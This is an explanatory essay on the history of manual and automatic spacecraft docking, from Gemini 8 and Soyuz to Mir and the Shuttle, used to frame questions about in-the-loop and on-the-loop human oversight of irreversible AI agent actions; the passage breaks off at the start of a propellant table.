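# Manual and automatic spacecraft docking, and whether people should keep direct control of irreversible AI actions

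## What is docking, and what do "manual" and "automatic" control mean?

In docking, one spacecraft flies gently into a port on another and the two join in orbit. American astronauts first docked by hand on Gemini 8 in March 1966, and the Soviet Union docked two uncrewed craft, Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188, in October 1967. For decades afterwards, the two programmes divided the work between pilot and machine in different ways. People now face a similar choice over AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. When an action can't be undone, should a person perform it, approve it, or only watch and be ready to stop it?

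### The stages of an approach

Engineers call the approaching craft the chaser and the other craft the target. The target usually only holds its attitude, the direction it points. *An Assessment of the Technology of Automated Rendezvous and Capture in Space* (Polites, 1998), a survey for NASA, divides the chaser's journey into three parts. Phasing brings the chaser to within about 40 kilometres of the target, proximity operations bring it to about 100 metres, and the terminal phase takes it to contact.

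Sources draw these boundaries in different places. *Rendezvous Integration Complexities of NASA Human Flight Vehicles* (Goodman and Brazzel, 2009) starts proximity operations when nearly continuous control replaces separate engine burns made hours or tens of minutes apart. For the Space Shuttle, this happened about 2,000 feet (600 metres) from the target. This boundary is more useful for asking who should fly because it depends on how the spacecraft is flown rather than on a round number of kilometres.

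Docking is closely related to two other operations, capture and berthing. In capture, as Polites uses the term, the chaser comes to rest beside the target and grasps it. In berthing, a robot arm on one craft takes hold of the other and sets it in place. Docking differs from both because the chaser is still moving when it arrives, and the mechanism needs that motion. On the Russian Soyuz crew ship and Progress cargo ship, a probe slides into a cone, a latch closes, and the probe retracts to pull the two craft together, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Things Work*. The current international standard, *IDSS IDD Revision F* (2022), divides docking into soft capture and hard capture. In soft capture, a ring with guide petals lines up the two craft, latches them and damps their motion. In hard capture, hooks close and seal the tunnel between them.

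Docking works only if the chaser arrives within narrow limits. Hinman and Bushman, two NASA engineers, pieced together an account of the Soviet system from open sources. Their figures for the space station Mir are based on documents about the docking of one module, Kvant. The table compares them with the values that the newer standard recommends to designers.

| At first contact | Mir (Hinman and Bushman) | International standard (*IDSS IDD Revision F*) |
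|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 0.1 to 0.3 m/s | 0.05 to 0.10 m/s |
| Sideways speed | under 0.1 m/s | up to 0.04 m/s |
| Sideways misalignment | 0.15 to 0.3 m | up to 0.10 m |
| Roll rate | under 0.7° per second | up to 0.20° per second |
| Pitch and yaw rate combined | under 0.6° per second | up to 0.20° per second |

A chaser that arrives too fast can damage both craft, but if it arrives too slowly, it may bounce off without latching. Russian mechanisms needed a hard impact to latch, which Polites counted as a drawback. According to Goodman's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations of the Space Shuttle* (2005), the American Gemini and Apollo craft docked at about one foot per second (0.3 m/s), but the Shuttle had to dock with Mir and the International Space Station at roughly a tenth of that speed.

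### Why approaches are slow

Hinman and Bushman report that a craft approaching Mir covered the last 10 metres at about 0.2 m/s. Anyone who noticed a fault at the start of that stretch therefore had about 50 seconds to understand it and act.

Shuttle crews worked to a more cautious guideline, the "0.1% rule". Brody (1990), in *Remote Operation of an Orbital Maneuvering Vehicle in Simulated Docking Maneuvers*, states it as an approach rate "no greater than 0.1 percent of the range", that is, of the remaining distance, in each second. At 100 metres the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 10 metres it is 0.01 m/s. Since the permitted speed shrinks with the distance, the distance r falls exponentially:

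dr/dt = −0.001 r, so the time from 100 metres to 1 metre is ln(100)/0.001 ≈ 4,605 seconds, or about 77 minutes.

The distance divided by the permitted speed is always 1,000 seconds, so a chaser travelling at the permitted speed that loses all control is about 17 minutes from contact, wherever it is (ignoring the slow drift that orbital motion adds). The craft closing on Mir at 0.2 m/s had 50 seconds at 10 metres, a twentieth of that margin. Approach speed is a design choice, and a slower approach leaves more time to correct errors.

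A spacecraft cannot follow the rule all the way to contact, because the remaining distance would shrink exponentially and never reach zero, and the one millimetre per second permitted at 1 metre is too slow to close a latch. NASA's working version reduced the speed in steps. Brody (1988), in *Spacecraft Flight Simulation*, gives these as 1.0 foot per second from 1,000 feet, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and finally 0.1 foot per second over the last 100 feet. The whole approach takes 2,683 seconds (about 45 minutes), including 1,000 seconds for the last 100 feet.

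Brody's 1988 report describes a test of how much of this caution is necessary. Ten aeronautics students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology flew a simulator of a small one-person craft after a few minutes' practice. They started 1,000 feet out, at speeds from NASA's 0.3 m/s up to 9 m/s. All of them took at most half the time of the 45-minute profile, and the quickest took 3.8% of it. Some missed on more than a tenth of their runs, though many of the misses were by only millimetres. The 1990 paper found that failures depended on the pilot and not on the starting speed, and it judged the rule "overly conservative for nominal docking missions".

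That verdict applies only to "nominal" conditions, meaning that nothing has gone wrong. The 1988 study took away the range and speed displays in one set of runs, but it never tested the students with a thruster stuck open. It shows that, when nothing goes wrong, a person can dock much faster than NASA's pilots did. A margin of 1,000 seconds is there for when something does go wrong, and the students' results don't show how large that margin should be.

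### The control loop

Whether a person or a computer flies the chaser, the same steps repeat. Sensors measure where the target is and how fast the gap is closing. A calculation turns those measurements into the change of velocity the craft needs. A person or a computer decides whether to make that change. If so, the thrusters fire, and the sensors measure again. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, divide the work in nearly the same way, into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function separately and to a different extent.

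Both "manual" and "automatic" docking therefore combine human and machine control. Gemini, the standard example of a hand-flown spacecraft, had a radar that measured range and bearing and a computer that calculated the velocity change needed for a correction during the approach. The two astronauts read the result from their displays, decided what to do, and used hand controllers to turn the spacecraft and fire the thrusters. They took over the sensing only near the end. According to Polites, the radar could no longer give an accurate range once the gap was down to somewhere between 60 and 15 metres, and from there the crew relied heavily on what they saw through the window.

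When a Progress docked with Mir automatically, machines ran the whole control loop. Its radio system, Kurs, measured the range from the delay of a returned signal and the closing speed from the shift in its frequency, and a computer used these measurements to fire the thrusters. Hinman and Bushman report that the computer also checked about 100 parameters every second and broke off the docking if any of them went outside its tolerance. Engineers on the ground still had some control over that decision because they could widen a tolerance, and in a few instances they did.

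Manual and automatic docking differed less in their equipment than in how they divided the work between people and machines. Polites remarks that the Russian automatic hardware resembled what American crews used for manual docking: computers, gyroscopes, accelerometers, optical instruments, radar and television cameras. Both methods also need data on the target's position, and an engineer quoted in NASA's *Space Rendezvous* (2015) says that a rendezvous will not occur without it. A pilot can supply some of that data by eye at close range, which is one reason a person remains useful when a sensor fails.

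### In the loop and on the loop

A person who takes part in docking may hold any of four jobs, and arguments about "human control" often slide from one to another.

Steering means moving the hand controllers, while approving a step means giving permission for someone else, or a machine, to perform it. In the Shuttle's dockings with Mir, different people did the two jobs. The crew flew to about 9 metres from Mir, stopped, held position and fine-tuned the alignment, then waited while flight controllers in Houston and Moscow decided whether to go ahead.

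Supervising means watching a machine that will carry on by itself, with the power to stop it. To stop a Progress or Soyuz docking under Kurs, someone only had to switch off the passive radio equipment on Mir, and the arriving ship would back away automatically. A backup has the harder job of finishing the task by hand when the machine cannot, which takes a pilot's skill, kept in practice and available at short notice. Soyuz crews could do this from their own seats. For a Progress with no one aboard, Mir's crew or ground controllers could do it over a radio link, using hand controls and a television picture.

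The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" sort these jobs by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop when the action goes ahead only if that person steers or approves it, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself but the person can interrupt. The line falls between two neighbouring levels of the revised scale of human-machine interaction on PetroWiki, an engineering reference site. The computer performs an action "if human approves" at one level and "unless human disapproves" at the next. A docking is therefore delayed if an approver is distracted, but goes ahead if a supervisor is. At 0.2 m/s, the last 10 metres give a distracted supervisor 50 seconds to start paying attention again.

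People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" more loosely in the military debate that made the phrases familiar. DiNapoli notes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that "human in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct involvement, while "on the loop" conveys oversight of an otherwise automated process. Human Rights Watch used stricter definitions in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. A weapon with a human in the loop could use force only on a human command, and a weapon with a human on the loop had an operator who could override it. The report also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) applies the same distinction between roles to AI agents, with a scale that runs from an operator who directs everything, through an approver, to an observer who has activity logs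 and an emergency off switch.

Brody (1991), in *Manned versus Unmanned Rendezvous and Capture*, says that "humans are good controllers but poor monitors", and points to accidents in nuclear plants and subway systems. This is an engineer's judgement drawn from other industries, not a measurement of docking crews. If he is right, people are poorly suited to a role on the loop, where their job is to monitor.

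### Why the dispute concerns the last few hundred metres

Over long distances, neither country left the calculations to a pilot's eye, because of how orbits work. Brody's 1988 report gives the standard equations for a craft moving near a target in a circular orbit. If the chaser starts level with the target and gives itself a short forward push of speed v, then after time t it has risen by (2v/n)(1 − cos nt) and moved forward by (4v/n) sin nt − 3vt. Here n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, 0.001158 radians per second at an altitude of 300 kilometres. After one full orbit of 90 minutes, a push of 1 m/s leaves the craft about 16 kilometres behind where it began, relative to the target, because the push lifted it into a larger orbit that takes longer to complete.

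Pilots don't fly that by instinct, nor can they fly it by sight, because just after launch the chaser may be several thousand miles from its target, far beyond the range of its own sensors. Goodman and Brazzel record that in Gemini, Apollo and the Shuttle programme, the most accurate positions for this stage came from computers on the ground, which also planned the burns because the spacecraft's own computers were too small. *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* likewise says that operators or computers on the ground generally control launch and phasing. Hinman and Bushman describe a Soviet burn about 97 kilometres from the station, controlled by either the ground or the onboard computer, that put the ship on a coasting path to a point 1.5 kilometres from the station.

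A person may still press the button for such a burn. Brody's 1991 paper calls it almost irrelevant whether an astronaut watches a countdown and fires the thruster or watches the computer fire it. The work is spread over hours or days, and the person adds little to it.

At close range, the same equations give results closer to common sense. A craft that moves at 0.2 m/s for 50 seconds goes forward almost exactly 10 metres and rises by about 0.6 metres. That drift is more than Mir's port could accept, so a pilot or computer must correct it throughout the approach. But the drift is slow and visible against a docking target, and a small thruster firing removes it. A trained person can do this, as can a computer with good enough sensors. The workload rises steeply at this stage, and Brody places the question of manual or automatic control here. Even then, there is a choice only when the spacecraft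 involved have both a crew and the necessary instruments. A ship must dock itself if it has no one aboard and no radio link to a pilot, and it must have a pilot if it lacks the sensors.

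## Why did the United States leave docking to pilots while the Soviet Union automated it?

The designers of Gemini, Apollo and Soyuz could choose which instruments their ships would carry, so they had some control over whether a ship needed a pilot to dock. People in the Soviet programme disagreed sharply about whether its designers had chosen well. Gerovitch compares two of their views in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*.

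General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of selecting and training cosmonauts, wrote a newspaper article in December 1968 that called Apollo 8's upcoming flight around the Moon an unjustified risk. In his private diary, he attributed the American lead partly to Soviet designers, who he said had "over-automated" their spacecraft and left the cosmonaut to watch the equipment. He thought that trying to make Soyuz fully automatic had delayed the Soviet Union by two or three years, and that it could otherwise have been first on the Moon. Boris Chertok, a leading designer of control systems, was proud of the same work. Soyuz could dock by itself, while Apollo needed its crew to do it, and Chertok counted the decision not to copy the Americans among the strengths of Soviet spaceflight.

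Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Kamanin trained the cosmonauts whom automation displaced and Chertok built the automatic systems. Kamanin's claim about the delay has some support from Valentina Ponomareva, an engineer and pilot who trained as a cosmonaut but never flew. Ponomareva (1998), in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration*, compares Soyuz with Gemini, which American engineers developed at almost the same time, and blames the Soviet lag on the stubborn pursuit of automatic docking. She overstates her case, though, when she writes that none of the first Soviet test dockings succeeded, because Kosmos 186 and 188 did dock. The claim about the Moon is weaker still, because the lunar programme had problems that a simpler docking system would not have fixed. Gerovitch describes how rival design bureaus duplicated each other's work and a project to fly around the Moon drew effort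 away from the landing. Of eight uncrewed launches for that project in 1967 and 1968, only one got a craft around the Moon.

### Weight, training and medicine

The United States gave its crews more control than the Soviet Union did even before either country had a ship that could dock. Vostok carried the first cosmonauts and Mercury the first American astronauts. Both ships were fully automatic, and both flew without a crew first. But Vostok's control panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while Mercury's had 56 switches and 76 indicators. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could turn the ship to the correct attitude and fire the rocket that brought it out of orbit. An astronaut could also do much more, including separating the capsule from its booster, triggering the emergency rescue system and switching to a second parachute.

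Spacecraft designers usually explain the difference by weight. Soviet rockets could lift the 4.5-ton Vostok, but Mercury had to weigh less than 2 tons. According to Ponomareva, Vostok's designers could duplicate almost every vital system except the braking engine, so they could rely on automation. In many of Mercury's systems, designers could duplicate only individual circuits or parts, so the astronaut served as the backup.

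The weight argument explains Mercury better than Vostok. Designers with weight to spare can use it for better manual controls or for a second set of automatic ones. They will assume it should go to the automatic ones only if they already believe that machines are more reliable than people, as most of Vostok's designers did. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the most senior, told the cosmonauts that automatic systems would in principle do all the work, to avoid human error. Yet the designers also admitted that their equipment was so unreliable that they needed the duplicates to bring the risk of failure down to an acceptable level. The weight argument doesn't fit Gemini well either. At 3.8 tons, Gemini was lighter than Vostok, yet it carried a radar, a computer and fuel cells, all of which the first Soviet ships lacked. NASA had the weight and the instruments for a good deal of automation on Gemini,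 but still gave the docking to the pilots.

Cosmonauts preferred to attribute the difference to the engineers' training. In their account, American spacecraft grew out of aviation, where designers respected pilots, while Soviet spacecraft grew out of artillery and rocketry, which had never carried people. Gerovitch finds too many exceptions for this explanation to hold. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Vostok, began by building and testing gliders, and two of his leading deputies had been prominent aircraft designers. In July 1963, when Korolev's bureau debated how to explore the Moon, the aircraft designer Pavel Tsybin argued for automatic craft, while the rocket designer Mikhail Tikhonravov wanted people aboard. Tikhonravov had also argued for making Vostok's controls completely manual.

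The cosmonauts' suspicion of the "artillerymen" was sometimes mistaken. During her training, Ponomareva noticed that Vostok's hand controller had yaw and roll arranged differently from an aircraft's. Her colleagues told her that artillerymen had built it, but aviation specialists from an Air Force research institute had designed it. They had changed the arrangement because a cosmonaut sat differently from an aircraft pilot and the controller was in a different place.

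The remaining explanation is that before Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, nobody knew whether a person would stay rational in orbit. The worry was real, but the doctors weren't the ones pressing for automation. The leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted to give Gagarin more to do, while Korolev wanted him to touch nothing. Korolev had reason to be careful, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had asked about Gagarin's stability only days before the launch, and Korolev had to vouch for him personally. Korolev's engineers put a digital lock on the manual controls and sealed the combination in an envelope on board. Two people separately told Gagarin the combination before launch.

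### A spy satellite and a Moon ship

Vostok is better explained by how its designers got permission to build it. In November 1958 the Soviet chief designers considered three proposals: an automatic reconnaissance satellite, a crewed ship for a short ballistic flight, and a crewed ship for orbit. The armed forces were the bureau's main customers, and the satellite suited them best. Feoktistov's group wanted the orbital ship, and promised that the ship could also fly without a crew as a reconnaissance satellite and bring back the entire camera set instead of a small container of film. One sceptical official asked who would be talking over the satellite's radio: "The photo cameras?" The proposal was approved anyway.

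That promise committed the designers to a ship that could fly itself. They finished its automatic controls by early 1960 and only then began on the manual ones. Gerovitch asks why Vostok had manual controls at all. The controls gave the cosmonaut a backup and widened the window for a controlled descent, but above all they offered reassurance that there was a way home if everything else failed.

Soviet docking came with the Soyuz program, and Ponomareva gives a practical reason for automating it. Soyuz began as part of a plan to assemble a Moon ship in Earth orbit. Uncrewed craft would perform four of the five dockings this required, so automatic docking became one of the plan's most important engineering tasks.

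The plan explains why Soviet engineers developed automatic docking, but not why they also made it the normal method for crewed ships. Ponomareva attributes that partly to habit, since engineers tend to carry a successful idea from one design into the next. She gives most weight to the general enthusiasm for automation in the 1960s. She says many engineers thought automation meant completely replacing human activity, and believed that a crewed ship's reliability depended entirely on its equipment.

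Soviet designers gave three arguments for automation. They could test an automatic ship without risking a crew, which saved time and money on the ground and made later flights safer. They could accept less exceptional cosmonauts and train them for less time. And automatic systems could correct errors in flight. The cosmonauts replied that a person could repair equipment and cope with unforeseen situations. They also objected that the designers built the machinery and then fitted the person in, when they should have decided first what the person would do.

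The argument about testing is the hardest for the cosmonauts to answer, because it holds no matter how good the pilot is. But it is only an argument for having an automatic system, and a ship can have one while its crew still does the flying.

### Who could influence the design

The designers won most of these arguments, largely because of how the Soviet Union organised its programme. It had no central agency like NASA. One ministry designed and built the spacecraft, while the Air Force trained the cosmonauts, who therefore had very little influence on the ships they would fly. They complained that spacecraft designers, unlike aircraft designers, did not regularly consult experienced pilots. Vasilii Mishin, who succeeded Korolev as chief designer, agreed that there was a problem but wanted to solve it by training his own engineers as cosmonauts. He even threatened that only engineers and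 scientists would fly. The two sides settled on a typical Soyuz crew of a military pilot in command, a civilian engineer, and a researcher whose seat would alternate between military and civilian candidates. The designers still avoided the word "pilot" and wrote of a "spacecraft guidance operator".

Soviet policy was less rigid than the vocabulary suggests. Soyuz had many more manual functions than Vostok, and Mishin recognised that manual control would let him do without some complex equipment. In January 1969 he insisted on trying a manual docking, although his minister pressed him to use the automatic system. After an automatic approach failed in 1974, the programme gave cosmonauts control of the last 200 to 300 metres, and after a manual docking failed in 1977, it made automatic docking the normal method again. Each of these reversals followed a single failure, which is weak evidence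 about either method, so they don't amount to a considered judgement about pilots or machines. Gerovitch stresses that controllers on the ground kept authority over important decisions, whoever was flying.

### Why American pilots kept the job

In a 1991 paper for a national review of American automatic docking, Brody wrote that the choice between human and automatic control would "not be made for technological reasons". He assumed that American engineers could by then do at least as well as Soviet engineers had 24 years earlier. He attributed the American reliance on pilots to the pilots' culture, missing equipment, and the way people perform.

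The culture came from military flying. NASA's commanders and pilots had nearly always been military pilots, and Brody says they wanted their hands on the "wheel". No crew had ever used the Shuttle's automatic landing system, and airline pilots used theirs only occasionally, to check that it still worked. Brody quotes Michael Collins, who flew on Gemini 10 and Apollo 11, asking whether the whole point of crewed spaceflight wasn't to put pilots in control. Buzz Aldrin, another Gemini and Apollo astronaut, had seen enough autopilots malfunction to want a manual backup.

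In Brody's example, the equipment was missing by choice, which is consistent with his main claim that the reasons weren't technological. American engineers knew how to make a laser rangefinder for docking, but the planners of Freedom, the space station that NASA then intended to build, had dropped it early in the design. Brody predicted that without it, or something similar, nobody would dock with the station automatically.

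The argument from human performance is that people, in Brody's view, control systems well but monitor them badly, and that pilots who seldom fly by hand lose the skill. Brody also quotes the psychologists Kantowitz and Casper, who wrote that an overloaded machine fails abruptly while an overloaded person gets gradually worse. They add that society wants people to bear ultimate responsibility for complex systems, even where a person makes the system perform worse most of the time. Unlike the other reasons, this one would hold even if machines docked better.

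Brody says little about money, but Goodman and Brazzel, who both worked on rendezvous at Houston, treat it as a major factor. They give several reasons why American docking stayed manual.

- NASA never required it to be automatic. Gemini, Apollo and the Shuttle had no requirement for automated rendezvous and docking. Orion and Altair, the ships that NASA was planning in 2009, did.
- Launch and return to Earth came first. They were more dangerous, so they had the stronger claim on money, weight, power and computer capacity. The Apollo command ship, for instance, lost its rendezvous radar in 1964 when engineers needed to save weight. By 1967 they had found that sightings through a sextant weren't enough for it to rescue a disabled lunar lander, and they had to adapt its radio to measure distance.
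- Procedures were cheaper than equipment. When a problem appeared, NASA preferred to give the crew a new technique over developing new hardware or software.
- Manual methods were simple and tolerated faults. Crews could estimate range from a transparent overlay on a television screen, and closing speed from two such estimates and a timer.

NASA's response to a problem with the Shuttle's thrusters illustrates the preference for procedures. The thrusters were much larger than those of Gemini or Apollo, and their exhaust could push or contaminate the craft that the Shuttle was approaching. Rendezvous specialists began to worry about this in 1973, but senior managers learned of the concern only in 1977, too late to change the design. The programme instead developed gentler approaches for pilots to fly and modified the flight software to brake with a different set of thrusters. Later it added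 laser instruments and software to help crews fly these approaches. To save money, NASA kept these tools separate from the Shuttle's main certified electronics. They could advise a pilot, but an automatic docking system would have needed them, or something like them, inside the control loop.

Leaving docking to pilots saved NASA money in development, but the cost of running the Shuttle rose over its life as crew procedures multiplied and each needed analysis, simulation and training. The initial choice was still understandable, because a ship built to carry trained pilots already has someone who can dock it, and the extra cost of using that person hardly appears in the development budget.

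### How astronauts and engineers shared control

John Goodman, who also wrote *History of Space Shuttle Rendezvous* (2011), says in Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question* that engineers decide case by case how much to automate, and he rejects the stereotype that pilots defeated engineers in the American program. The crew of Apollo 8 asked NASA to automate the slow roll that kept the sun from overheating one side of their ship, so that all three could sleep at once. Collins was enthusiastic about keeping pilots in control, but he came back from Apollo 11 asking for automation of a job that had required him to type hundreds of digits into the guidance computer without an error. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts trained, worked on automatic rendezvous and capture with the Shuttle itself, according to the centre's paper *Space Shuttle Program*.

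The best-known history of this bargaining, Mindell's *Digital Apollo*, is about landing on the Moon. It follows both the astronauts' desire for control and the development of the Apollo Guidance Computer, which guided the spacecraft. The astronauts wanted to be more than "spam in a can". In all six landings, the commander took over from the computer and used the stick to bring the lander down.

The commander's stick controlled the engine only through the computer, which turned the commander's inputs into a desired pitch angle and vertical speed and then held the lander to them, according to a review of the book for the National Space Society. The reviewer concludes that the computer flew these "manual" landings. That slightly overstates the computer's role, because the commander still decided how the lander should move. This arrangement gave the astronauts the decisions they cared about and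 left the continuous small corrections to the engineers' software.

NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* reports that engineers also reworked Apollo's rendezvous software to need far less input from the crew than they had first planned, while making sure that the pilot could always monitor the automatic system and apply a backup solution. They found no simple rule for dividing the work, but they generally automated tedious and repetitive tasks and left the pilot to choose which data source to trust and when to switch to a redundant system.

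### What an organisation's choice can prove

American crews docked by hand for decades, and it is tempting to conclude that NASA had found pilots to be better at it. The inference works only if NASA would probably have stopped using pilots had they been worse. Its strength depends on a ratio:

P(NASA uses pilots, if pilots dock better) ÷ P(NASA uses pilots, if machines dock better)

The second probability is also high, because the crews wanted to fly, no requirement obliged designers to automate, and budgets favoured new procedures over new equipment. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.80, their ratio would be about 1.2, and someone who began with even odds that pilots were better should move from 50% to about 54%. These figures are invented, but any two high values this close together would also produce a small shift. The Soviet choice is also weak evidence, because a programme that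 planned to assemble a Moon ship from uncrewed craft would have developed automatic docking even if pilots were better at it.

Manual docking made sense for a ship that already carried trained pilots, as automatic docking did for one that carried nobody, so none of this shows that either country chose badly. But those reasons depended on the particular ships and budgets, and a programme with different ones would need to check whether they still hold before drawing the same conclusion.

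NASA valued its pilots but relied more and more on automatic modes as Apollo went on. Soviet designers distrusted operators but gave the Soyuz crew far more to do than the crew of Vostok. These choices are more informative because they went against each side's habits. Ponomareva describes the two countries as arriving at semi-automatic control from opposite directions. NASA later went further. According to *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021), in 2011 it required the critical systems of its new commercial crew ships to work autonomously, with the crew able to override them in every phase of flight. But computers were far more capable by then than in the 1960s, so the requirement is weak evidence about whether NASA should have automated Gemini or Apollo.

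## What did American crews achieve by hand?

The first American attempt to fly up to another object in orbit failed. In June 1965, soon after Gemini 4 reached space, James McDivitt tried to hold position beside the spent second stage of the rocket that had launched him and Edward White. According to Drew Ex Machina's *The Forgotten Mission of Gemini 4* (2015), the ship had no radar and only half the propellant planned for later missions. Without radar, McDivitt had to judge the distance by eye, and when he thrust towards the stage, it came no closer. NASA called the exercise off early because he was using up propellant and the flight's managers cared more about White's spacewalk.

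McDivitt had run into the orbital effect described earlier, where thrusting towards a target ahead soon leaves a ship further behind. Neither the crew nor the engineers in Houston had properly worked this out before the flight.

### Ten rendezvous and four missions that docked

The next crew, on Gemini 5, practised the burns needed for rendezvous by chasing an imaginary target. On 15 December 1965 Gemini 6-A flew up to Gemini 7 in the first successful rendezvous, though the two ships could not dock. By November 1966, six crews had completed ten rendezvous. In *Summary of Rendezvous Operations*, Evans and Czarnik give much of the credit to analysis, simulation and training on the ground.

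Most of the ten followed one pattern. Ground controllers computed the early burns, which put Gemini into an orbit that stayed a constant height below the target's (15 nautical miles, or 28 km, on the first missions). The ship's radar and computer then worked out the intercept. When the target was about 27° above the horizontal, the crew fired the thrusters to move towards it and coasted for roughly a third of an orbit, making two small corrections 12 minutes apart. Over the last few kilometres the pilot braked by hand, guided by the radar and the view through the window.

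The planners chose this path partly so that a crew could fly it if the guidance system broke down. They pointed the main burn straight at the target so that a pilot with no other reference could aim by eye. They also timed the approach so that sunlight lit the target before the burn, the target's lamps showed against the stars during the coast, and the Sun rose again for docking. On Gemini 10, they delayed the rendezvous from the third orbit to the fourth to give the crew time for its many navigation tasks.

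Gemini 8, 10, 11 and 12 each docked with an Agena, a rocket stage that NASA had fitted with a docking cone. The Gemini 11 crew docked soonest, 1 hour 34 minutes after launch, according to the reference site American Spacecraft.

Three other attempts never reached the point of docking, and no pilot was to blame for any of them.

- **Gemini 6** lost its Agena on 25 October 1965, when the stage failed on its way to orbit. NASA cancelled the launch and later flew the mission as 6-A, with Gemini 7 as the target.
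- **Gemini 9** lost its Agena on 17 May 1966 because the rocket carrying it failed.
- **Gemini 9-A** reached a substitute target in June 1966 and found the launch shroud still covering the docking port. Workers unfamiliar with the shroud had not known what to do with some loose straps and had taped them down, according to *An Angry Alligator*, a history of the mission. A NASA test manager drew three lessons: simulate the whole process, keep experienced people on the job, and follow written procedures exactly.

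An automatic ship would have done no better in any of these cases. The Gemini 9-A crew couldn't dock with their target, but they still practised by making three rendezvous with it.

### Gemini 8

Neil Armstrong and David Scott flew the first docking on 16 March 1966. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* (1966) contains both the engineers' reconstruction and the pilots' account. The crew made nine burns over nearly six hours and stopped 46 metres from the Agena target vehicle. They held position for 36 minutes, moved in, and stopped again about a metre away to inspect the cone and latches. They then closed at about 0.23 m/s and touched less than 5 centimetres off centre. The docking was complete 6 hours 33 minutes after launch.

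The joined craft flew steadily for 27 minutes before the crew noticed that they were rolling and yawing. They had switched off Gemini's attitude control and left the Agena's running, and they neither saw nor heard Gemini's thrusters firing. They concluded that the Agena was at fault and commanded its control system to shut down. They were out of contact with Houston, on the far side of the world, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Gemini VIII's Near Disaster* (2021).

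Armstrong switched Gemini's thrusters back on and nearly stopped the rotation, but it returned when he let go of the hand controller. The crew then saw exhaust from an Agena thruster when they believed it was shut down, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. They turned the Agena's control system back on, but that didn't help. They switched Gemini to its backup electronics. They also began a test with Gemini's thruster system completely off, but abandoned it because the craft were already turning too fast.

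Armstrong and Scott feared that the Agena might break apart and explode. They slowed the rotation enough to avoid a collision, undocked, and backed away at about 1 m/s. By American Spacecraft's figures, they had been docked for 41 minutes 50 seconds and had spent nearly 15 minutes of that time on the problem.

Once the craft were apart, the crew could tell that Gemini was the faulty one because it kept spinning faster. An electrical short had left its thruster 8 firing. Undocking removed the danger from the Agena but made the spin worse, since the thruster now had much less mass to turn. The rotation reached about 300° per second, or 50 turns a minute.

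The hand controller no longer seemed to work, probably because some circuit breakers had opened. The crew shut down the whole manoeuvring system and switched to the separate thrusters that Gemini carried for its return to Earth, which came in two independent rings. Once Armstrong and Scott knew that these thrusters worked, they turned one ring off to save its propellant and stopped the spin with the other. Before they left orbit, the gauges showed 4 pounds of propellant in the ring they had used and 23.5 pounds in the other. They then tested the main system and traced the fault to thruster 8.

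Because the crew had used the re-entry thrusters, NASA ended the three-day mission early. They landed in the western Pacific less than 11 hours after launch, within 13 kilometres of the planned point. They missed the spacewalk, one of the flight's two primary objectives, and eight of its ten experiments. But they had saved themselves and their ship. The Agena also survived. Controllers put it through eleven more manoeuvres, and four months later the Gemini 10 crew used it as a second target.

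Gemini 8 is good evidence that two pilots can recover a ship from a fault nobody had prepared them for, without help from the ground. It is weaker evidence about docking, which had gone almost perfectly before the trouble began. The pilots' first diagnosis of the fault was reasonable but wrong, and they corrected it only after taking an action that made the ship's spin more dangerous.

### Finishing without radar

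Gemini 11 had radar trouble just before the last correction of its approach. The crew calculated the burn from charts and made it, but it was only 0.6 m/s, and Evans and Czarnik thought the rendezvous would have succeeded without it. Gemini 12, in November 1966, was a harder test because its radar failed before the main intercept burn, and James Lovell and Buzz Aldrin had to fly the whole intercept by backup methods.

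Aldrin was unusually well prepared. His 1963 doctoral thesis was about guiding a crewed rendezvous by the line of sight to the target, according to Wooster Physicists' *Dr. Rendezvous*, and on Gemini 12 he repeatedly measured the angle to the Agena with a hand-held sextant. He also wrote *Onboard Operations for Rendezvous*, a paper in NASA's *Gemini Summary Conference*, with two engineers, Kramer and Hayes. It explains backup methods that let a crew calculate a burn from a few readings and a chart.

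The crew needed two numbers. One was the change of speed along the line to the target:

Δv along = closing rate required − closing rate measured

The other was the change of speed across that line, in the plane of the orbit:

Δv across = (turning rate required − turning rate measured) × range

The turning rate is how fast the line of sight to the target rotates. Charts gave the values required for a good intercept. Gemini's instruments could not measure the turning rate accurately enough, so the crew noted the target's elevation twice and divided the change by the time between readings. They had to take care, because a small error in angle has a large effect at long range. At 30 nautical miles (56 km), an error of 0.1° between two readings 200 seconds apart changes the calculated velocity by about half a metre per second.

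The crew could not train for every combination of partial failures, so engineers wrote one procedure each for the total loss of the radar, the computer, and the inertial platform, which tracked the ship's attitude. If one of these components failed only partly, the crew would use whatever good data it still gave.

| Component lost | Speed change along the line of sight | Speed change across it |
|---|---|---|
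| Radar | Ground tracking, or the value planned before flight | Angles read from the computer |
| Computer | Range and closing rate from a dial | Angles from the attitude indicator |
| Platform | Range and closing rate from the computer | Sextant, and the target's movement against the stars |

A crew without radar had no other good source of range, so for Gemini 12's burn Lovell and Aldrin applied 22 feet per second (6.7 m/s) along the line of sight, exactly the value planned before launch. They had the skill to complete the rendezvous, but they also had an accurate orbit to start from and a platform that still worked.

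Crews found losing the platform the hardest failure to handle in training, and Evans and Czarnik report that simulated rendezvous without one had a relatively low chance of success. No crew lost the platform in flight, so Gemini's perfect record after Gemini 4 doesn't show what crews could have done without it.

### What the approaches cost in propellant

Evans and Czarnik compare the propellant each crew used, from the intercept burn onwards, with the theoretical minimum. The radar column in the table comes from their descriptions of the flights.

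| Rendezvous | Working radar? | Used (lb) | Minimum (lb) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
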